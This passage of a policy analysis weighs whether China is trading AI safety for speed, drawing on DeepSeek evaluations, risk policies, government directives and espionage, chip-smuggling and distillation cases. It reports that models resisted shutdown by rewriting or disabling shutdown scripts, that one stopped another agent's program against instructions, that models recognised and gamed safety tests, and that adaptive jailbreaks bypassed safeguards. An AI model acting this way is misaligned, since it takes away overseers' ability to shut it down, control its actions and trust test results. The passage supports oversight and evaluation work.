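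CAISI's newer evaluations do not settle the matter, because they measured ability. In spring 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but did not repeat the jailbreak or hijacking tests. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute, UK AISI, also measured ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. UK AISI and CAISI published the assessment on 23 July, a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before it released the weights. Outsiders can therefore test an open-weight model, at least for hacking, before its weights are released and can no longer be recalled. It is unknown whether Moonshot ran similar tests,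 or would have held back the weights after a worse result.

Even quick tests, if repeated for every release, would produce a series of results over time, which the existing one-off evaluations don't. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, covering jailbreaks and hijacking among other things. Three days is enough only for quick tests. The think tank's aim is partly to discourage other countries from adopting Chinese AI.

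### Tests by Chinese organisations

Two Chinese organisations tested DeepSeek models in autumn 2026, and both compared them with earlier versions. One of them, Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in five areas: hacking, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model substantially safer than the April version of V4 Pro. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas.

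The less comfortable results depended on guardrails, the filters a developer adds around a model in its own service:

- Without guardrails, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down in 40 percent of relevant cases. With them, the figure was 12 percent.
- Attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.
- Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, and helped most with biological risks.

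The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. The Center for a New American Security reports that an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, had already scored 38.6 percent on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6 percent.

DeepSeek commissioned and paid for this assessment. Concordia AI says that it agreed the fee in advance, whatever the outcome, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI still has an interest in winning further work from Chinese developers. The shutdown result brought DeepSeek bad press, which is some evidence that the arrangement worked as described. Commissioning the test was unusual for a Chinese company, since most companies that had previously paid for outside safety audits were American, as 范 (2026) notes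 in *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本*.

The assessment came after release, however. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) dates the model to 13 August and the assessment to 25 November, 104 days later. By then anyone could have downloaded the weights. If DeepSeek ran comparable tests before August, it has not disclosed them.

Fangcun AI, another Beijing group, tested the newer V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service in October, without money, free computing or special access from the company. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations and that the model behaved better than earlier V4 systems in several, including scenarios about blackmail and dangerous tools. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests, but this fell to 2 percent when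 Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In another test, it stopped a different AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The two shutdown figures are similar but come from different models and test designs, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The more useful finding is that a tester paid by DeepSeek and one with no funding from it both found its newer models safer than its older ones. One would expect the opposite if the company had been giving up safety to catch up during 2026. This evidence covers only one company's models, and the improvement could reflect better training, with no change in how much DeepSeek tests.

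Concordia AI also runs a broader monitoring project. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* presents the project's first results, from 2025, covering 15 developers in several countries. It explains that the project exists because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and occasional outside tests don't track changes over time. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the project's risk indices had risen severalfold. Such a rise could come from more dangerous models, weaker safeguards or both, so the indices are worth following firm by firm.

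### DeepSeek's risk policy

In December 2025 DeepSeek had no published safety framework, unlike all the leading American companies, according to *Leading AI companies' safety practices are falling short, new report says*. DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes it as an internal policy, and the public version is a 12-page summary.

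The policy covers hacking, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model available and with the leading closed models that customers can use, then puts it in one of three tiers. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) gives the requirements for publishing the weights:

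| Tier | Ability in a risk area | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

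DeepSeek also says it will test every model without guardrails before publishing its weights, whatever the tier. Approval for its online service will not count as approval for the weights. Concordia AI found that the model was much less safe without the company's filters, and these two rules address that weakness.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that they come from management, safety, law, policy, model development, product and operations, with outside experts invited when necessary. DeepSeek promises to keep the teams that evaluate safety separate from those that manage releases, but the committee includes people from departments that want the product released.

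The red lines draw on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. This is separate from the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 issued by China's cybersecurity standards committee. The framework from Concordia AI and the laboratory uses red lines for intolerable levels of risk and yellow lines for early warnings. A developer can deploy a model routinely below the yellow line, should add safeguards and limit deployment between the lines, and should stop beyond the red line. The laboratory has applied the framework by testing models for hacking, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*). Adopting the framework is voluntary, and DeepSeek relies on expert judgement where an outsider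 would want numerical limits.

The tiers depend on what rivals have released, so a model of fixed ability gets lighter treatment as rivals move ahead. If an American company releases a much stronger closed model, a DeepSeek model that would have been L3 may become L2. If another Chinese lab publishes stronger weights, an L2 model may become L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. V4 Pro 0813 would probably have been L1 throughout, because Concordia AI placed it below the best open-weight models in every area.

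Lighter checks on a model that trails public ones can be reasonable, but under the tiers, DeepSeek could run fewer checks as the gap widens even if nobody is trying to save time. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that DeepSeek was trading safety for speed. To avoid this mistake, the observer should record which rival models DeepSeek used for comparison and ask whether the checks would have been lighter if those rivals had not improved.

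The policy promises more testing. Like Beijing's recent tightening of its rules, this fits poorly with the claim that a wider gap leads to carelessness. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. American labs had also made conspicuous gestures of caution shortly before. 刘 mentions that OpenAI had described pausing internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Caution may spread between rivals, just as carelessness might. The timing is also consistent with damage control after the shutdown headlines a week earlier.

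### Checking whether DeepSeek follows its policy

刘 doubts that companies will keep the safety commitments they set for themselves when these conflict with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to the American pledges that have already been weakened.

DeepSeek says that the model card for each future release will state the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing. Releasing weights without this statement would break that promise, and outsiders can check for it. If the statement appears, an observer should look for the tier in each risk area, the rival models used for comparison, the dates of the tests without guardrails, and the results. A paragraph saying only that the company evaluated all relevant risks would technically keep the promise but tell observers very little. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analysis of safety margins for the most capable models,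 so some of these details may never become public.

Outside tests could then check the numbers. Suppose DeepSeek reports that a model without guardrails resisted 70 percent of jailbreak attempts, and testers who download the weights the same week find that it resists 65 percent with a similar method. The report is probably honest. If they find 15 percent, either DeepSeek used much easier attacks or it didn't run the test properly. (These figures are invented.)

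The most convincing sign would be a decision that went against DeepSeek's commercial interests. It might offer a model through its own service but withhold the weights for two months while it fixed a problem, or the committee might refuse a release just as a rival was gaining customers. A company that wrote the policy for show would be unlikely to do either. DeepSeek would also need to explain any delay, because a shortage of chips or a wish to earn money from the service first could also keep weights private. AI Safety in China has noted a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is a pattern to look for, but staging alone doesn't show what a company checked between stages.

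### Models that recognise tests

All of these measurements have become less reliable because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Concordia AI saw this often in its tests of shutdown resistance and urged caution about those results. Fangcun gave a similar warning. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do.

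Safety tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If the model would misbehave at rate r in real use and recognises a share a of the tests, the tester will measure a misbehaviour rate of r(1 − a). With r at 40 percent, the tester will measure 40 percent for a model that recognises no tests and 8 percent for one that recognises 80 percent of them. The tester would report a fivefold improvement, although both models would misbehave equally often in real use.

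A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also misbehave more if it treats the scenario as fictional. Concordia AI's 40 percent could therefore be too high or too low. The improvement that both Chinese testers found in DeepSeek's newer models is uncertain for the same reason. Some of it might come from better recognition of tests, which is hard to rule out because recognition rose so quickly during the period they compared.

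Models from the leading state also recognise safety tests. In tests by the research group Neo Research, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus recognised evaluations nearly 80 percent of the time, more than any other model tested, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research's co-founder, Clement Neo, says the difference is that Western labs such as Anthropic have invested heavily in research on the problem, while Chinese labs have concentrated on capability. If so, Chinese developers could know less about their own models than Western developers do, even when the models recognise tests equally often.

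Testers can record how often each model mentions being tested and compare only models with similar rates, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test distorts the results of ability tests less, since a model can't solve a hard hacking problem just by knowing it is being tested. It could still fail on purpose or refuse.

A lab may also have a new, innocent reason to test less if its models can recognise tests. It might drop a two-week behavioural test because its models always recognise it and the results are no longer informative. To an outsider, this would look the same as cutting a corner, and it would also save time. If the lab then spent the two weeks on harder tests, or on watching its own staff use the model, it probably changed its method for a good reason. If it instead launched two weeks earlier without replacing the test, there would still be reason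 to suspect it of trading safety for speed.

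## Reading government directives to accelerate

If a Chinese lab dropped a safety test, it might have acted on its own. To connect the lapse with the state, an observer needs evidence that officials ordered, encouraged or knowingly allowed it. The most direct evidence would be a written instruction. Governments publish many documents that call for faster AI development, but few of them mention a safety check. An observer who read them all as orders to neglect safety would conclude that nearly every country with an AI industry was reckless.

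### Ranking a directive

A directive's weight depends first on who issued it. A State Council document guides every Chinese ministry and province, while a deputy minister's speech creates few obligations. To relax a safety check, the issuer also needs authority over it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the filing system, so an industry official can tell a lab to hurry but can't excuse it from filing.

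A deadline puts more pressure on developers than a general aim does, especially if money or careers depend on meeting it. Officials who would lose a promotion over a missed target have a reason to overlook a skipped check, even if nobody told them to. The subject of the directive also matters. An order to put AI in every hospital may lead to unsafe hospital software, but hospitals can use models that already exist, so the order gives a lab little reason to rush out a new frontier model.

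The most informative detail is whether the directive waives a safety step. The examples in this scale are invented:

| Rank | Kind of directive | Example | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slogan | A minister urges labs to lead the world | Almost none |
| 2 | Plan with a dated target | Half of all factories should use AI by 2028 | Very low |
| 3 | Target backed by money or careers | Governors whose provinces miss the target lose promotion | Low |
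| 4 | Pressure aimed at the frontier, naming no check | A lab loses state computing power unless it matches the best American model by June | Moderate |
| 5 | Order that overrides a named check | The regulator lets three labs launch before they finish their security assessments | High |

The ranks measure how strongly a directive suggests that a state is trading safety for speed, not how much harm the directive could do. A rank 3 campaign that put faulty AI agents in thousands of offices could do more damage than a rank 5 waiver for one chatbot. But the campaign is weaker evidence, because a government with no intention of giving up safety could easily issue any directive in the first three ranks.

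A deadline can also override a check that the directive doesn't mention. Filing a new public service in China can take several months. If a ministry told a lab in March to launch such a service by the end of April, the lab would have to miss the deadline or launch before the filing was complete, unless the regulator sped up its review. An observer should compare each deadline with the time the required checks normally take, and use rank 5 if a lab can't finish the checks by the deadline.

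*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that Beijing already has the tools to make companies adopt safety policies if it wants to. Leaving those tools unused may be unwise, but it does not lower an existing standard, as waiving a required test would.

### China's plans

AI Plus is the Chinese government's main programme for spreading AI through the economy. Officials had used the slogan since 2024, and in August 2025 the State Council turned it into a plan with deadlines. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, by the American think tank SCSP (2026), gives the plan's best-known targets, which are more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (phones, cars and other devices with built-in AI) by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

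The issuer is powerful and the dates are firm, but the targets are for how widely AI is used. A company that uses a year-old model in its call centre counts as much toward adoption as one that buys the newest model, so China could in principle reach 90 percent without catching up with the United States. The plan also includes a section on safety and does not waive any checks. The plan belongs at rank 2, or at rank 3 where local officials' careers depend on results. SCSP notes that local officials have their own incentives to build computing centres and show that people are using AI.

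Those incentives could still make people careless. A city that wants to report high adoption might connect agents to its public services before testing them properly. This would trade safety for speed but do little to close the capability gap, so an observer should record it separately from shortcuts at the frontier.

The State Council set the AI Plus targets seven months after DeepSeek released R1, when Chinese developers appeared to be catching up. That timing doesn't suggest panic about a growing American lead. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles and links the recent acceleration in adoption to DeepSeek's breakthrough. Domestic success may have motivated officials at least as much as worry about American progress.

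The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, bears more directly on frontier AI. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party endorses AI Plus and calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in fields such as chips, machine tools and basic software. Better chips would help Chinese labs train stronger models, so this is partly an instruction to catch up. The language is about as urgent as published Chinese planning gets, but it applies to making the inputs to AI, which doesn't require anyone to skip testing a finished model. The same recommendations call for stronger AI governance, including laws and ethical rules. Rank 3 seems fair for the technology drive, given the state money behind it.

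State investment in developers is harder to rank because money alone is not an instruction. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes leading Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. A shareholder might demand a quick release, but a lab that can survive losses can also wait. An observer would need to know the terms of the investment. A grant conditional on launching by a certain date is much more suspicious than subsidised computing power with no deadline.

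The two committees' chairmen are critics of China who want Congress to act, and they stress market share more than haste. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe using cheap exports to create lasting dependence on Chinese technology. A government with that aim wants models that are good enough and widely used, but it doesn't necessarily need to be first.

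Shortages also push China toward mass adoption. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese labs have focused on efficiency because they have fewer advanced chips and much less capital than American labs. Efficient models are cheap to run, which suits a plan to deploy them widely.

Beijing may still care about the frontier. Choyleva (2026) argues in *China is betting on spreading AI* that China can pursue frontier AI while deploying it widely. An essay in American Affairs criticises Americans for judging the race by their own favourite measures, such as frontier benchmarks, but also treats Beijing's desire for international AI leadership as beyond dispute. In its published plans, the state has set numerical targets mostly for adoption.

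### What Chinese leaders say about safety

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In September he said in Washington that AI must stay under human control, and he repeated this when he met President Trump in Shenzhen in November. These statements are slogans for caution, and a government that was secretly cutting corners on safety could easily make them too.

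In September, several American AI leaders renewed calls to slow frontier development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". This response doesn't by itself show that China is putting speed before safety. China was refusing a new restriction, not dropping an existing one, and a freeze at current levels would also preserve the American lead, so even a careful laggard would have reason to distrust a proposal from the leader's companies.

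SCSP argues that the American debate sets safety against speed, while the Chinese debate mostly sets political control against speed. The Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control, while the state planning agency and the industry ministry, both central to AI Plus, favour speed. The division is rough, because the industry ministry also helped issue rules on labelling AI content and one of its institutes is building a safety benchmark.

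A September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fits SCSP's description. Chen listed six categories of AI risk and began with political security, including the danger that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better risk monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing down.

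The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so anyone classifying these documents could mistake a security directive for a safety one. A directive to strengthen *anquan* might require tests for dangerous abilities, or it might only require better censorship. Before counting it as a safety measure, an observer should find out what a developer would have to do differently to comply.

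China also has a smaller community concerned with frontier risks, meaning dangers from the most capable models. It includes the Shanghai AI Laboratory and academics who have joined international AI safety initiatives. The government's latest AI safety framework also recognises the risk of losing control of AI. But SCSP judges that this community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries.

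According to SCSP, Chinese developers usually worry more about breaking rules on political content than about crossing a future danger threshold, because breaking those rules can jeopardise their business. A lab with those priorities might neglect tests for dangerous abilities even if no official had told it to hurry.

Officials might give frontier risks little weight because they doubt them. *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. A government that accepted this advice might do little about loss of control even if China were ahead. That could be a serious mistake, but China's lag would not be the cause.

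### The September 2026 agreement

Before 2026, the United States and China last held official talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao Qian's *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held a first discussion during trade talks in September. At their summit in Washington later that month, the two presidents agreed to establish a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

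The official accounts match almost word for word. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) refers to an "AI Dialogue", while the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence". Neither contains a commitment to slow down or run a particular test.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.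 EconoTimes notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

The agreement is weak evidence that Beijing is careful, since talking doesn't delay a release. It could become more useful if the two governments start exchanging testing methods, because an observer could watch whether China keeps taking part after a major American launch. Withdrawing then would be suspicious, though a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs could also cause a withdrawal.

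### The leader on the same scale

*Winning the Race*, the Trump administration's national AI plan of July 2025, directs federal agencies to find and remove rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI regulations when awarding AI-related funding. It also calls for research on controlling and understanding AI systems, and for government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models. The plan fits rank 4 because it is meant to clear obstacles for AI developers but does not cancel a specific safety test.

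Trump's statements in 2026 were blunter than Xi's. According to SCSP, he called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China, and before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. If Xi had said these things, many observers would have cited them as proof that a lagging state was sacrificing safety to catch up.

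The clearest rank 5 directive in either country's public record is also American. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, ending a specific duty to report safety tests. Three days later, a new order made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. The revocation removed a check on frontier developers while the United States was ahead, although companies could still run the tests and a new president had political reasons to undo his predecessor's work.

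| Directive or statement | Deadline | Main subject | Safety step removed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus targets | 2027 and 2030 | Wide use | None | 2 to 3 |
| China's five-year plan | 2030 | Wide use, chips and other core technology | None | 2 to 3 |
| *Winning the Race* | No general deadline | AI development, infrastructure and use | No named frontier test | 4 |
| Revocation of Biden's order | Immediate | Frontier models | Duty to report safety test results | 5 |
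| Trump's statements in 2026 | None | AI in general | None, though he opposed new limits | 1 |

The table compares published documents, so it probably makes China look more cautious than it is. An American president usually has to publish an order to change a rule, while Chinese officials can give a company instructions in a private meeting.

American practice also shows how much a government's speeches can differ from the checks it places on AI labs. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to create a "de facto" preapproval system for frontier models. Anyone who had followed only Trump's speeches would have expected the opposite. Xi's speeches could be equally misleading about what Chinese labs have to do.

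### A directive that would count as evidence

The strongest Chinese evidence would be an order from the CAC, or from a body above it, that let particular labs skip a particular check because the United States was ahead. A leaked notice might tell three labs to launch new services at once and complete their security assessments within six months, "in view of foreign competition". The notice would show that a standard had fallen, that the gap was the reason and that the state had ordered it. The observer would then only have to establish that the labs saved time. (The notice is invented.)

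No such Chinese directive is publicly known. The softened draft rules of 2023 and the delayed AI law are the nearest cases, and neither removed a safety check already in force.

ChinaTalk asked how the Party would react when a Chinese lab produced a model as capable as Mythos. That seems to have partly happened in September 2026. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that month that Z.ai's newest open-weight model was comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattack tools. The known public response was the October proposal for export controls on AI technologies, which would tighten the rules slightly. A government determined to catch up whatever the risk might instead have told Z.ai to press ahead.

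The lack of a known waiver is only slightly reassuring, because a government that wanted labs to skip checks would have good reason to keep the order secret. Suppose an explicit waiver would have a 10 percent chance of becoming public if Beijing were trading safety for speed, and a 0.5 percent chance if it weren't. Finding a waiver would then raise a 30 percent suspicion to about 90 percent, while finding none would lower it only to about 28 percent. These numbers are invented, but finding a waiver would still shift the estimate far more than finding none under any realistic assumption about how rarely such orders leak.

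## What espionage, chip smuggling and distillation cases show

A secret order to skip safety checks might never leak, but prosecutors can search private messages and company records, and some of what they find comes out in court. American officials and companies have accused many Chinese firms and individuals of taking AI technology. It is tempting to treat every case as proof that China will do anything to catch up, but the accusations cover three kinds of conduct, and the evidence against the Chinese state differs between them:

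| Conduct | What they take | Who acts in the leading cases | Evidence of state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets | Confidential designs and software | An employee with plans for his own company | Weak, after a judge overturned the espionage counts |
| Evasion of chip controls | Restricted chips, which the buyers pay for | Traders and people in the server industry | Little for direction, some for tolerance |
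| Unauthorised distillation | A model's answers, as training material for another model | AI developers | Disputed, though US agencies say Beijing may have known |

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own, Zhisuan. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, the Justice Department described the theft as being for China's benefit.

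Unlike theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the conduct would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that Judge Vince Chhabria had thrown out all seven espionage counts against former Google engineer Ding because prosecutors had not proved this. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He upheld the theft counts and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

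Prosecutors had some evidence of a link to the state. VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding cited China's national AI policies to investors. In late 2023 he applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government, saying he would help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. But applying for the government's support does not necessarily mean he was working for it, and The Wire China notes that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed the secrets to anyone.

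Even the original verdict would not have shown that Beijing directed the theft. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. An economic espionage charge is therefore not enough by itself to show a state operation. The timing doesn't suggest that the capability gap prompted the theft either, because Ding started copying files ten months before GPT-4 came out.

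People also steal secrets when no country is lagging. Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer who became an Uber executive, was sentenced to 18 months in prison for stealing secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His sentence was six months longer than Ding's.

### Smuggled chips

Chip smugglers usually pay for the chips, and their offence is sending them somewhere American rules forbid. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 AI chips. American prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China, and Taiwanese prosecutors have detained an Nvidia employee in a smuggling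 investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Charges and detentions don't prove guilt, and profit could explain all of this conduct without any order from Beijing.

The largest estimate of the trade comes from SemiAnalysis. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, put the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts, measured by the power they draw. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The public part of their argument has four steps:

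1. More AI chips leave the countries that make them than data centres outside China report installing.
2. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Some difference is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears only in China's figure.
3. The trade category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so the price has to identify the AI servers. Shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged roughly $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary machines.
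4. Adding up the suspicious trade gives at least $11 billion for 2026.

These steps make large-scale diversion hard to doubt, but they don't account for the full estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 each, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers. If each draws 10 to 15 kilowatts, a rough figure for an eight-chip AI server, they need about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate must come from other years, other routes or SemiAnalysis's private data, which it sells to subscribers. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

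China's customs service counted these imports, so officials could have noticed very expensive servers arriving from countries that don't make them. This suggests that Beijing tolerates breaches of American export rules, which is different from letting a Chinese lab skip a safety test.

Chinese companies can legally get some access to restricted chips, for example by building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad. If smuggling fell, the cause could be a switch to legal routes rather than weaker demand from Chinese labs.

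### Distillation accusations

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. It is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill a rival's model without permission. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using fake accounts to copy Claude. Osmonbekov (2026) noted at the time that American export controls did not cover this conduct.

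The most detailed accusations came in February. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
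| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic attributed the accounts using internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are specific enough to take seriously, but outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. None of the three companies had replied when TechInformed published its article.

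The accusations grew in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and mentions one distillation case involving the company's strongest class of models. The Israeli news site ynet reported that Anthropic now attributed more than 35 million interactions to DeepSeek and Moonshot alone. Some were questions from the two companies' own users, which the companies had allegedly passed to Claude without telling the users.

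The new total is about ten times the two companies' combined figure from February, but copying didn't necessarily increase tenfold. The new total includes users' questions, and Anthropic may have become better at finding the accounts.

American agencies supported the accusations on 8 September. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and said Beijing might have known about the copying. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, and told Washington to stop smearing it. Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation*, adds that Beijing warned of retaliation.

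Two weeks later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that China's internet regulator was investigating the two companies. According to Sputnik, officials visited their offices and questioned executives out of concern that military, police and business data had reached an American firm. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) notes that Alibaba was not the focus, although its alleged campaign was larger. The regulator seems to have objected to data leaving China, not to the copying.

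The investigation is some evidence that the regulator hadn't known the companies were passing on users' questions, and therefore that nobody in the central government had ordered them to. It is more plausible that officials tolerated the copying, because they almost certainly knew about the accusations in February and there is no known order telling the companies to stop.

### Why case counts mislead

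It would be convenient to count cases each year and read a rising total as growing desperation. But the number of prosecutions depends on how much conduct is illegal and how much of it investigators catch, as well as on how much conduct there is. Suppose traders send 400 shipments of advanced chips to China every year, and half of them break the rules:

| Situation | Shipments | Illegal shipments | Share prosecuted | Prosecutions |
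|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 400 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Investigators' staff doubles | 400 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Instead, a new rule bans the other half | 400 | 400 | 5% | 20 |

Prosecutions double in both of the later situations, although the traders do exactly what they did before. (The numbers are invented.)

US export rules can loosen as well as tighten. On the day the Justice Department announced the Texas guilty pleas, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved customers in China, so one of the two chips in the case was about to become legal to sell there under licence. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued another export rule as part of a wider tightening, which could lead to more cases even if the flow of chips stays the same.

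Enforcement also follows political priorities. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. Under it, prosecutors accused Anming Hu, a professor in Tennessee, of hiding ties to a Chinese university, not of stealing secrets. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reports that a judge acquitted him on every count. Counting the campaign's indictments as thefts would have wrongly included his. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that Chhabria couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if another country had been involved.

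Cases also become public well after the theft, and one theft can appear in the news many times. Ding began copying files in 2022. He was arrested in 2024, faced new charges in 2025, and was convicted, partially acquitted and sentenced in 2026. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned Zhisuan, along with an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three related partnerships. All of these events concern copying that ended in April 2023, so a count of announcements would wrongly suggest that Chinese espionage was growing in 2026.

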